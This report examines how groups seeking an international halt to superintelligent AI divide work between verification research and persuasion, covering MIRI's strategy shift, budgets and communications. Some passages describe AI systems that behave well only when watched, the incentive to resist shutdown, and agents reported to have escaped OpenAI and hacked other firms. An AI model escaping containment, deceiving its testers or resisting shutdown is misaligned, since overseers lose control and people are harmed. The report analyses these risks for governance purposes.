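# How organizations that want AI development halted split effort between verification research and public persuasion

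## What would it take to halt advanced AI development?

Several organizations campaign for governments to stop companies from building ever more capable general-purpose AI. Their members expect the leading AI companies to reach artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, before anyone knows how to make such a system safe. Researchers call the technical core of that safety problem alignment, which is getting an AI system to reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Alignment pessimists think researchers are very unlikely to solve this problem before ASI arrives. They want a halt, an enforced international stop to the development of more capable general-purpose AI until the work can proceed safely.

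The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, spent two decades on technical alignment research and now works on governance research and public communication. ControlAI is an advocacy group that briefs lawmakers and advertises to the public to seek an international prohibition on ASI. It published this strategy as *The Direct Institutional Plan*. PauseAI Global is a federation of local citizens' groups that protest and lobby for a pause on the most powerful AI systems.

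In September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that seek a ban. Two weeks later, Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's chief executive, urged governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to act without waiting for another warning shot. A national ban would fall well short of what the pessimists think necessary.

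### The case for a halt

The argument for a halt starts from timing. In *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025), MIRI's researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it took two decades. To them, recent progress in machine learning seems to have brought such AI within reach. Progress could speed up further if AI systems come to do AI research themselves, since each generation would then shorten the wait for the next. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI proposal, cites independent experts whose median dates for reaching that level run from 2028 to 2033.

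The pessimists also doubt that safety will keep up. Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, which gives them no direct way to set or read the goals that result. A system that shares its developers' aims can look identical in tests to one that behaves well only when observed. MIRI argues that almost any wrong goal is dangerous, because having more resources helps a system achieve nearly any goal and being shut down hinders it. No test can reproduce the situation in which an AI really could take control, so the first real trial comes when failure cannot be undone.

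Events in 2026 bear on both steps. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents inside OpenAI escaped in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. The agents were capable enough to break into firms, and one of the best-resourced developers in the world failed to contain them. Both facts fit the pessimists' predictions, though neither shows that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

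MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively. Few experts go that high, and the case for a halt does not need them to. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said in Greenberg (2026), *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, a podcast interview, that his own estimate wanders between roughly 25 and 75 percent depending on the day, and that any of those numbers is unacceptable. Scher and colleagues argue from 10 percent, pointing out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. (Most respondents, then, put it lower.)

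If 10 percent is enough, the remaining dispute is whether something less drastic than a halt would reduce the risk. The main rival idea is to have early, roughly human-level AI systems do the alignment research, in which case a short pause might suffice. Scher and colleagues reply that systems weak enough to trust may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may not be trustworthy. They concede that the plan might work, but object that nobody can be confident enough in it to stake everyone's life on it, which is an argument about the burden of proof. Someone who thinks alignment is merely difficult could accept all the figures above and still prefer a shorter slowdown.

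The pessimists also acknowledge that waiting means forgoing benefits. Bourgon calls a superintelligence that people could steer the best thing humanity could build, and he would leave today's chatbots and specialized scientific tools alone. They conclude that superintelligence should not be built yet, and that the halt should come soon rather than at the last moment, because nobody knows which training run would produce a dangerous system. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares the situation to driving toward a cliff edge in fog. An early halt is also more practical, because once a dangerous system exists, governments have to police who runs it as well as who trains the next one.

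### Why one company or one country is not enough

Bourgon told Greenberg that if Anthropic or Google DeepMind stopped tomorrow, a less cautious company would take the lead. The heads of those two companies have made the same argument publicly. According to Bourgon, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos that he would like to go more slowly but that stopping alone would not help, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he and Hassabis could probably agree to proceed carefully but China would not stop.

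The same logic applies to states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a deal between the United States and China with no enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years. These figures measure how long rivals need to reach the current frontier. How much longer they would need to reach ASI is unknown, so the real delay could be longer. But if ASI built anywhere threatens people everywhere, a single determined holdout is enough to undo the effort. In its policy proposal, PauseAI (2024) urges individual countries to pause immediately but says nobody can expect them to sacrifice their competitive position for long while others continue.

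Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* therefore lists a stop by any one of these firms as an alternative route to a global pause. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a moratorium on chip production that a single state might impose alone as a last resort. Either measure would leave installed chips running, so it would help only if it came before companies had enough chips to develop advanced AI.

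### The stages of a halt

Reaching a working halt takes several steps, which persuasion and verification research can both advance. Persuasion means changing the minds of the public, lawmakers and officials through books, advertising, briefings or protest. Verification research means finding ways for one state to check that another is keeping an agreement, from inspections to devices attached to computer chips.

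| Stage | What has to happen | Work that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Voters, lawmakers and officials learn that many experts fear extinction from ASI | Persuasion |
| Willingness to pay | Governments accept slower AI progress and the advantages they lose with it | Mainly persuasion; better verification can lower the price |
| Negotiation | The United States, China and other states settle limits and terms | Persuasion to bring them to the table, research to give them terms they can check |
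| Verification | Each state confirms that the others are keeping to the limits | Verification research |
| Enforcement | Members act against violators and holdouts | Research to detect a breach, political will to respond |
| Upkeep | Members adjust the limits as technology changes and stay committed for years | Both |

Verification research matters earlier than its row in the table suggests. With crude methods, inspectors can confirm that a data center is idle but struggle to tell permitted work from forbidden work, so a halt that relied on these methods would shut down a good deal of harmless activity. More precise tools would let more chips keep running, which would make the halt easier to accept.

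Governments could start negotiating before they are ready for the whole package. Bourgon would begin with regular talks between the US and China and a modest first deal, such as a promise by both to prevent the open release of models with dangerous hacking abilities. Each government could check compliance by looking at what the other's companies publish. MIRI has also drafted an example agreement as a starting point for leaders who decide to act.

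Verification can expose secret projects, but catching a violator is of little use if nobody will act. When a state breaks the rules openly or never joins, the members have to choose among export controls, sanctions and more forceful disruption, all of which have downsides for the states that use them.

Maintaining a halt is the stage people most easily forget. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the arithmetic operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. A fixed cap on the size of training runs would therefore become less effective over time. After two years at that pace, a run just under the cap would produce a model as capable as one that had earlier taken about nine times as many operations. The members would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research on algorithms, possibly for decades and through many changes of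 government.

MIRI proposes that governments build an "off switch" first, rather than take the stages strictly in order. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report by MIRI researchers, describes this as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for halting on demand. Officials who doubt the extinction argument might still want it to respond to terrorism or a lesser AI accident. Barnett and colleagues warn that without serious work now, a halt will be hard to carry out later "even if there is will to do so".

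### What "political will" consists of

Almost everyone who wants a halt agrees that governments lack the political will for it, by which they mean the readiness to seek a halt and accept its drawbacks. To be ready, a government's leaders have to know of the risk, put it ahead of other business, accept the economic and military losses, and trust that rivals will comply. A government can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

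After more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour of ControlAI consider basic awareness the primary bottleneck. They write in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that most of the people they meet have never heard the extinction argument in plain terms. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Alfour divides the work into getting attention, informing, persuading and prompting action. Alfour considers persuading, in the narrow sense of getting people to care, the easiest part, because people who hear of a threat to their lives already care about it.

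A commenter on that essay objected that politicians risk little by signing a statement, and doubted that any member of the House of Commons counted an AI takeover among their top five issues. In other settings, too, people can know of a danger without ranking it high. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) offers psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a threat that has no link to their own lives. CFG's *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization* summarizes message tests with 1,063 respondents, in which existential risk did worst of all the themes in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. These results are a problem for anyone who hopes for a mass movement about extinction. They are weaker evidence of what a minister would do after a private briefing, and Miotti and colleagues counter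 that a public with only a vague dislike of AI will settle for half-measures that do not stop ASI.

PauseAI argues that politicians who are persuaded of the risk still lack an incentive to act. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing and believes it, but does nothing because no voter has ever written to her about it and acting would mean fighting a growing industry. They say a real member, Saskia Bricmont, told them much the same at their Brussels conference, where she agreed with them and asked for more public support. One remark is weak evidence, though the mechanism is familiar from other causes. MIRI's *Take Action* also tells readers that policymakers focus on what their constituents demand.

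A halt would also slow general-purpose AI, give up the American lead and hurt financial markets. Scher compares the roughly $10 billion market for CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments restricted in 1987, with Nvidia's $4 trillion stock market value. These figures measure different things (a product's market and a company's share value), but the AI industry clearly has far more to lose than the CFC industry did. PauseAI accepts that politicians who fully understood the risk might still refuse to slow down at home because of these losses.

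Trust is the part of political will that verification research addresses most directly. Scher and colleagues expect the US and Chinese governments each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A government that believed in the danger and was willing to accept the sacrifices of a halt could still refuse to sign an agreement because it expected to be the only one to comply.

People disagree about how separate these parts are. A leader who believes that ASI would destroy whoever builds it has no advantage to give up and little reason to cheat, so convincing leaders of the danger would remove much of the sacrifice and the mistrust. As Bourgon puts it, "Nobody wins in a race to be the first to lose control." This reasoning holds for a leader who is nearly certain, but it is weaker for one who puts the danger at 10 percent and expects the rival to race regardless. Amodei has put the chance of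 a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and Anthropic continues to build AI. Company heads face different pressures than presidents do, but the example suggests that awareness alone may not be enough.

Outside the campaign for a treaty, "political will" has an even broader meaning. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* applies it to enforcing safety practices that experts already know and companies neglect. The essay cites a tentative estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the risk of an AI takeover is about 45 percent with today's level of effort and about 7 percent under a strong international agreement. Political will in this sense is a matter of degree, and some of it would be useful even without a treaty.

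### What a binding constraint is

The binding constraint on a halt is the obstacle whose easing would most raise the chance that a halt happens. If the leaders of the United States and China have barely heard of the danger, a better device for monitoring chips changes little for now. Once that obstacle eases, another may become the binding constraint. For example, the leaders may be ready to sign but unable to check on each other, in which case more briefings would change little.

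Tamper-resistant chips and trained inspectorates take years to prepare, so governments could not obtain them quickly once they decided to act. The main obstacle to a halt today may therefore differ from the main obstacle at that point. Miotti and colleagues are describing today's obstacle when they call awareness the bottleneck, while Barnett and colleagues are worried about the later one.

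## Why did MIRI turn from alignment research to communications and policy?

MIRI had changed direction several times before it turned to politics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption once he looked into the problem, and around 2003 MIRI switched to working out how to make such AI safe. Malo Bourgon recounts this history in MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, which put policy and communications ahead of research. He wrote that the staff should ditch any old MIRI belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong and move on.

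### The research that failed

In 2017 MIRI began a new research program to look for an alternative to the usual way of training AI, one that would make a system's thinking transparent and its goals easier to set. By December 2019 its researchers felt they were making steady progress but were disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

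Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the theory was flawed. If the problem is too hard, other researchers will probably fail too, but if MIRI executed a good idea poorly, its failure is little evidence about anyone else's chances. Outsiders cannot easily judge, because MIRI kept most of the research private. Soares also thought the work was going too slowly for the time left before AI reached human level. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee still called a failed research push from this period the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing.

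This failure alone did not lead MIRI to turn to politics. The options its leaders listed in December 2020 were all alignment research. They could host a wider range of approaches, commit to a new one after some exploration, or carry ideas from the failed program into later work. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting research on a smaller scale, debating with others in the field and writing up its views. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone" and that people could only hope for a miracle and try to prepare for it. Even then, according to Bourgon, MIRI had much more hope in some technical solution than in an international agreement, because an agreement seemed so obviously hard to reach and enforce.

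### What changed in 2023

Bourgon gives two reasons for the change: MIRI's hope in technical solutions had fallen further, and its hope in communication had risen. The first owed something to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, which impressed some of the staff more than they had expected. It now seemed more plausible that companies could reach dangerous AI with few new ideas or none. When MIRI polled most of its researchers that fall, their median forecast for human-level general AI was nine years away. (The mean was 14.6 years, with one researcher at 52.)

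The second reason was several pleasant surprises in 2023. In March, *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced by an international agreement. It was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week, and Harlan Stewart, who runs MIRI's newsletter, reports that it led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. Many non-specialists hearing about the danger for the first time reacted more sensibly than MIRI had expected. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, also issued warnings. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In December, Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, and three other senators invited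 Bourgon and 15 others to a forum on AI risk, which Schumer opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

These events are good evidence that ordinary people and senators would listen to an argument that MIRI had mostly addressed to technical audiences, but much weaker evidence that any government would make the sacrifices a halt would require. Schumer's question was less remarkable than it sounds, since the forum's title included the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Company heads who signed the extinction statement also kept building the technology, as Bourgon himself told Canadian lawmakers (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2025). MIRI did not claim to have won anyone over to a halt, and Bourgon wrote that public opinion would have to shift further before governments changed course. But MIRI was choosing between alignment research, which had just become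 less promising, and communications and policy, which had gone better than anyone there expected.

### A plan MIRI expects to fail

MIRI's first objective under the new strategy was to make the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its second was to communicate its views to a broad audience and make the subject normal to discuss, which Bourgon described as support for the first. Research came third, and included some alignment work and studies to help the policy and communications staff.

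Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. To answer him, a critic would have to name a better plan, because MIRI already agrees that a treaty is improbable. The weakness of the argument is that it depends on comparing two small chances that nobody can measure. Bourgon also thought that even if lawmakers were not yet ready to stop large training runs, the work could set precedents for them to build on if a serious AI disaster, short of extinction, later alarmed them.

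MIRI cut back on alignment research even though it wants decades to solve alignment. This is partly because Soares and Yudkowsky believe humanity should not attempt the problem at its current level of intelligence. They would first make people smarter, for example by running an emulation of a human brain on a computer, and leave alignment to these enhanced humans. Others at MIRI have more hope in ordinary research.

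In June 2024 MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, whose theorists study what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team but no longer expected this kind of work to pay off in time. One reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* asked why an organization that wanted a pause would not at least sponsor the research meant to be done during it. Someone on MIRI's side replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but its leaders had too little hope for this line of work. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the split, but after talking to the team decided that the theorists would be better off outside an organization that did not believe in their work.

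### The off switch

In January 2024, MIRI's preferred policy was a moratorium. Until governments were willing to impose one, it proposed that they build an off switch so that they could halt AI development whenever they later chose to. The technical part is knowing where the specialized chips are and being able to turn them off or check what they are doing. The legal and institutional parts are less developed. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's researchers list as open questions whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, who in the government would give the order, and whether the world would need a new agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites.

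Governments might use the switch to stop only certain activities, or to stop them only for a while, and a first version might work only inside the United States. With the strongest version, a coalition of states or the UN Security Council could stop all dangerous development and deployment for decades. Whoever controls such a switch could abuse it, and a false alarm would be damaging. MIRI's researchers think shared control and rules that bind every member equally would reduce the risk of abuse.

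Some parts of the switch are much closer to ready than others. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to sending inspectors into a data center or confirming that a chip factory has closed. But nobody has a working prototype of a chip that reports its own location or enforces limits on its own use. The number of chips to find is also growing. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would increase tenfold in two years. A government that starts late would therefore have more chips to track and cruder tools for tracking them. It might also be too late to control dangerous models that companies had released or thieves had stolen.

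Building an off switch would also take political will, and MIRI's researchers write that getting key decision makers on board is the hardest part. They would be asking for less than a halt, since a government could register chips and admit inspectors without yet giving up any progress in AI. It is unclear whether officials find this much easier to accept. "Branding is hard," Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee in November 2025, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, before explaining that an off switch would not mean shutting down all AI development. He had left the off switch out of his five-minute opening statement and used the limited time to raise awareness, describing the danger and urging Canada to start a global conversation and have the heads of AI companies testify under oath.

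MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in April, presents the off switch, once just a fallback, as the first stage of the only path that MIRI's researchers consider acceptably safe. A long halt would probably follow.

### The communications strategy of May 2024

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, set out the persuasion side of the plan in the organization's communications strategy at the end of May 2024. The goal was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Duleba worried that lawmakers, who work by compromise, would dilute a weaker request until it no longer protected anyone. Duleba thought they would pass strong enough laws "if and only if" they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

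MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Since many of them cannot check MIRI's technical claims, Duleba also wanted to reach the advisers they trust, particularly people with national security experience who are used to thinking about risk. MIRI did not expect to convince most recognized AI experts and did not think it had to. It wanted to reach the general public because elected officials try to please voters. It still wanted to reach deeply technical readers because they were its strongest advocates and the only people able to hold its arguments to a high standard.

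Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, save up credibility and stick to ideas that politicians consider respectable, but MIRI refused. Duleba wrote that many other groups were already taking the diplomatic approach, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a watered-down version. MIRI could fill the gap this left. Duleba also thought audiences had grown numb to political maneuvering and would notice someone who spoke plainly. The most important reason, Duleba thought, was probably that a halt is so much to ask for that only the full message could motivate it.

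The case is coherent but rests more on judgment than on results. Duleba admitted that the effect of op-eds, podcasts and interviews was hard to measure, that MIRI was new to this work and probably making mistakes, and that it might lose some invitations in the short term by being blunt. The claim about understanding is also too strong. PauseAI describes an imaginary member of the European Parliament who understands the danger but does nothing without pressure from voters. Duleba partly concedes this point by planning to reach the public.

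Duleba distinguished durable "rock" material, such as books and websites, from "wave" material that reacts to the news. Someone might hear of the danger on a talk show, look up MIRI's website or read its book, and then follow MIRI on social media, where regular posts would help them keep the subject in mind. MIRI lacked material for almost every step of this cycle and decided to produce the durable kind first, because work that stays useful for years is the most valuable. It planned a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to omit. The book became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. More reactive work came later, and MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, in June of that year.

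Duleba also listed what the team would not do. It would not organize protests or other grassroots campaigns, which did not suit MIRI's strengths and which other groups were already running, although some staff joined protests on their own. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, partly because Duleba thought nobody could show the most worrying ones until it was too late. MIRI's governance researchers were more interested in demonstrations, and a year later they listed harmless ones among the ways to win over decision makers. The team also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because MIRI already depended too heavily on his time and energy and wanted other spokespeople.

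### The dissent inside MIRI

A footnote to the January 2024 update contains a dissent signed only "Lisa". This is almost certainly Lisa Thiergart, the only Lisa whom Bourgon thanks for comments. She managed MIRI's research program, according to Stewart's newsletter.

Thiergart agreed that MIRI could contribute to a push for effective regulation in the short term, but she thought its greater comparative advantage over the medium and long term was in research. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more people for experimental work, but not to revive its old program. The research she had in mind would support regulators, for example by helping to write safety standards, and could also draw on MIRI's theoretical experience.

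Thiergart also thought the debate lacked strong technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for why AI is dangerous and why precautions make sense. She favored presenting these to governments' scientific advisers, regulators and decision makers in AI laboratories over making philosophical arguments to the public. She thought influencing the laboratories and building a scientific consensus would achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Regulators also had to work out which measurements of an AI system a rule could rely on. She considered this a priority for at least the next year or two and wanted organizations other than the AI companies to help.

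Much of the research Thiergart proposed was a form of persuasion, so she disagreed with the new strategy mostly about whom to persuade and with what evidence. Her case about audience depends on the goal. Laboratory leaders can make their own systems safer, and officials with good measurements can write better rules, but if Bourgon is right that no company can usefully stop alone, convincing the laboratories cannot produce a halt. Her case about evidence is stronger, because an adviser who doubts a philosophical argument may still accept an experiment, and MIRI had few experiments to offer.

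MIRI quickly took up part of her proposal. According to MIRI's staff biography *Lisa Thiergart*, she founded the Technical Governance Team in February 2024, the month after the dissent appeared. The team's early plans included studying weaknesses in companies' safety policies, proposing alternative standards and answering governments' requests for comment, all close to the proposal in the footnote. The team later worked on how states could verify a halt.

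Thiergart later left to direct a task force on protecting AI laboratories against the most capable attackers, including hostile states. The task force aims to let American laboratories put the highest level of security in place within one to three months of choosing to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lisa Thiergart*. Like the off switch, which was meant for governments, this project does the slow technical work now so that it is ready when companies are willing to use it. MATS, a research training program, reports in its profile *Lisa Thiergart* that her team is building mock secure data centers with leading AI companies, the audience she had wanted MIRI to court.

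Some outsiders also thought MIRI was neglecting technical people. One commenter on the June 2024 newsletter argued that MIRI's comparative advantage was in technical communication, and that critics it failed to answer would testify against a shutdown in Congress. The commenter also thought that if the United States stopped AI development, researchers who had dismissed MIRI might take jobs in countries that had not stopped. Another reader preferred that MIRI spend its time on influential newcomers, such as national security officials, whose questions differ from those of researchers. This reader is probably right about whom to talk to first to get an agreement signed. But a halt would be harder to police if most AI researchers considered it baseless, so neglecting them could make an agreement harder to keep in force.

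### Did the change do harm?

One critic commented under the January update that MIRI would probably fail to gain much political influence but would put people off technical research. If so, the change would have left the world worse off than if MIRI had done nothing. A reader of MIRI's update on the forum LessWrong wrote that its "giving up" had severely demoralized young people who might have worked on the problem. Someone replied that they had also found the news demoralizing but had kept working. They argued that people should do what they think will work and not pretend otherwise to keep up morale. Neither gave figures on how many researchers left the field or never entered it.

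A more substantial objection is that MIRI lost hope too soon. Another LessWrong reader thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. Physicists in the late 1800s searched for the ether for decades because they all assumed absolute rest existed, and progress came suddenly when Einstein dropped that assumption. So a field can look stuck shortly before a breakthrough, though plenty of stuck fields stay stuck, and alignment researchers have limited time. Still, if MIRI's theorists had shared too many assumptions, their failure would be a poor guide to what people with different ideas could do.

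Other commenters worried that if MIRI told everyone that alignment was nearly hopeless and researchers then made progress, or seemed to, the public might stop listening to anyone who called for a pause. One reader of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* thought MIRI already had a poor track record but considered the core concerns sound. Someone on MIRI's side replied to the worry about credibility that MIRI should report what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. The same person added that policymakers do not need to accept the whole view. They can confirm fairly easily that the problem is unsolved, that experts disagree about how to solve it, and that many leading researchers see a serious chance that it won't be solved in time. That may be enough to convince a cautious government that a halt is justified, but MIRI's own change of strategy rests on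 the stronger belief that researchers will almost certainly not solve the problem in time.

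## How does MIRI divide its money and staff?

In 2023, the year before MIRI announced its new strategy, research made up 84 percent of its program spending. In 2025, research made up 32 percent and outreach, the accounting category that covers most of MIRI's persuasion work, made up 68 percent. The table's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025), and its 2025 figures come from the *Financial Statements* for 2025, which auditors approved in July 2026. The last row is a projection that MIRI (2025) published with its year-end fundraiser.

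| Year | Research | Outreach | Operations and fundraising | Total | Outreach as a share of program spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $5.1M | $0.9M | $1.0M | $7.1M | 16% |
| 2024 | $3.2M | $1.8M | $1.5M | $6.5M | 35% |
| 2025 | $1.8M | $3.8M | $2.1M | $7.7M | 68% |
| 2026 (projected) | $2.3M | $3.2M | $2.6M | about $8M | 58% |

MIRI spent more than it had expected. In late 2024, it projected spending $5.6M that year (MIRI, 2024), and a year later it projected about $7.1M for 2025.

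In 2023 MIRI's research was still largely on alignment, and the Technical Governance Team (TGT), which studies verification, did not exist until February 2024. MIRI's tax filing for 2024, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), describes its research program entirely as technical work on AI governance. Verification research therefore grew from almost nothing while total research spending fell. The accounts do not separate the TGT's costs from those of other researchers, so its exact share is unknown.

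MIRI's managers divide salaries between the headings by estimating how employees spent their time. Pay for research, including benefits and payroll taxes, fell from $2.6M in 2024 to $1.5M in 2025, partly because the Agent Foundations team left in mid-2024. Another reason is probably that Soares and Yudkowsky spent much of 2025 on their book, which would move their pay from research to the other heading.

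The book also accounts for much of the rise in outreach spending, which more than doubled in 2025. Only about a quarter of the increase went to pay. Spending on outside contractors rose from about $100,000 to nearly $1M, and advertising rose from $250 to $350,000. Book sales and royalties brought in $378,000, but MIRI says the book cost far more than that to produce and promote. Spending could easily look different in a year without a book launch, and MIRI projected lower outreach spending for 2026.

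### The projection for 2026

MIRI planned to put about 58 percent of its 2026 spending, excluding operations, into outreach and 42 percent into research. Pay was almost equal, at $2.0M for outreach and $2.1M for research. The gap came from program costs, which were $1.2M for outreach and $0.2M for research.

A governance researcher needs little beyond a salary to write a paper, but a public campaign has to pay for advertising, contractors and travel. An organization that divided its staff evenly between research and persuasion would therefore still spend more on persuasion.

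The projected even split in pay is hard to reconcile with MIRI's audited accounts, which show $2.2M in outreach pay and $1.5M in research pay for 2025. Under the projection, research pay would rise by about 40 percent and outreach pay would fall slightly, even though MIRI was preparing to hire more communications staff. MIRI may have classified the same people differently in the two documents. It also warned that the projection was oversimplified and left out many caveats.

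The split between research and outreach is also imprecise, because MIRI books most of its governance work as research but some as outreach. If the outreach portion came to $450,000, moving it to research would make the two totals equal. Research also includes a small amount of alignment work, which leaves less for verification. At the end of 2025, for example, MIRI held $193,000 that donors had reserved for a research program named after Sam Eisenstat, a researcher outside the TGT.

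A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked how MIRI had divided its budget among past projects and which of them had succeeded. The published figures are not detailed enough to show either.

### The fundraiser and the large gifts

MIRI paid for its change of direction mostly out of savings. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 had let it go six years without a fundraiser, and in 2024 it took in less than $600,000 in contributions and grants. Its net assets fell from $23.8M at the start of 2023 to $12.4M at the end of 2025. The shift toward outreach therefore reflects its leaders' choices more than current donors' wishes. In late 2024 MIRI did not know whether the people who had funded its alignment research would pay for communications and policy work.

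MIRI sought $6M in its December 2025 fundraiser, including a $1.6M grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that depended on matching donations. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that individuals gave $1.8M, which secured the whole grant and brought the total to $3.4M. This was well short of the goal but the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser. About 155 returning donors supplied 62 percent of the individual donations, and 195 new donors supplied the rest. The returning donors show that some earlier supporters stayed, but these figures don't count those who left.

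Two large gifts then more than covered the shortfall. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9M to complete the goal, and shortly afterward Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10M. With the fundraiser, the total came to $16.3M, about two years of spending at the projected rate, and 61 percent of it came from Moskovitz. MIRI reported that its reserves had roughly tripled and that it could hire and make ambitious plans with more confidence, but it did not announce how it would divide the money between its teams.

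The $8M projection predates both gifts. MIRI thought then that its spending could pass $10M if it grew quickly, and it now has more room to do so.

### The communications team

The communications team had two members at the start of 2024. Rob Bensinger had done most of the work alone since 2014, and Duleba had joined full time in September 2023. The team hired Stewart in February and two writers, Joe Rogero and Mitchell Howe, in April. At the end of the year Duleba stepped back to work with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien took over some of the management.

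Howe admits in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that some of the team were disappointed by how little they published that year. The new website missed its planned launch dates, partly because of problems with web developers but more because the team found it hard to make a technical and upsetting argument approachable without losing MIRI's precision.

They also disagreed about their readers. Senior staff knew from long experience how clever people go wrong when they follow MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had taught difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences. Each group doubted the other's approach, and by spring Duleba had concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to finishing anything. A retreat in August resolved some of the differences. Rogero tried services for testing messages quickly, and Duleba held long conversations with people who had heard varying amounts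 about the danger. Howe still said several messaging ideas needed testing. A year later, after spending $3.8M on outreach in 2025, MIRI was still looking for someone to measure which arguments worked.

Good spokespeople were also hard to find. Duleba had wanted MIRI to depend less on Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky made all three of the 2024 media appearances that Howe highlights. This seems to have improved since, as the interviews and talks that MIRI highlighted in June 2026 featured Soares and Bourgon.

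By late 2025, MIRI's communications team had about seven full-time employees, including Soares and Yudkowsky. MIRI did not yet know whether it would add one or two people or many more, partly because of money. In December, MIRI (2025) advertised for two to eight, with most salaries between $80,000 and $160,000. In its March newsletter, MIRI (2026) said the team had grown from 5 people to 13, though the 5 apparently excludes Soares and Yudkowsky. Eight salaries in the advertised range total $0.6M to $1.3M a year. MIRI had projected only $0.6M to $1M for new staff across the whole organization in 2026, so the eight hires may have used all of it.

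Part of the enlarged team launched AI StopWatch in May, after a month of private testing. It publishes two to five posts every day, plus a daily digest that also goes out as a podcast. In *Against the AI framing multiverse*, Howe describes news coverage in which AI is useless in one article and taking every job in the next, so that people outside the industry cannot form a coherent picture. Howe wanted a site to recommend to journalists, a member of Congress or Howe's mother.

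StopWatch covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that people who come for the wider coverage will be more willing to consider its views on the long-term danger. The site's tagline still mentions extinction, but Howe is happy to supply arguments to readers who want to stop the AI race for their own reasons. This approach is softer than Duleba's in 2024, which was to motivate people with the full message.

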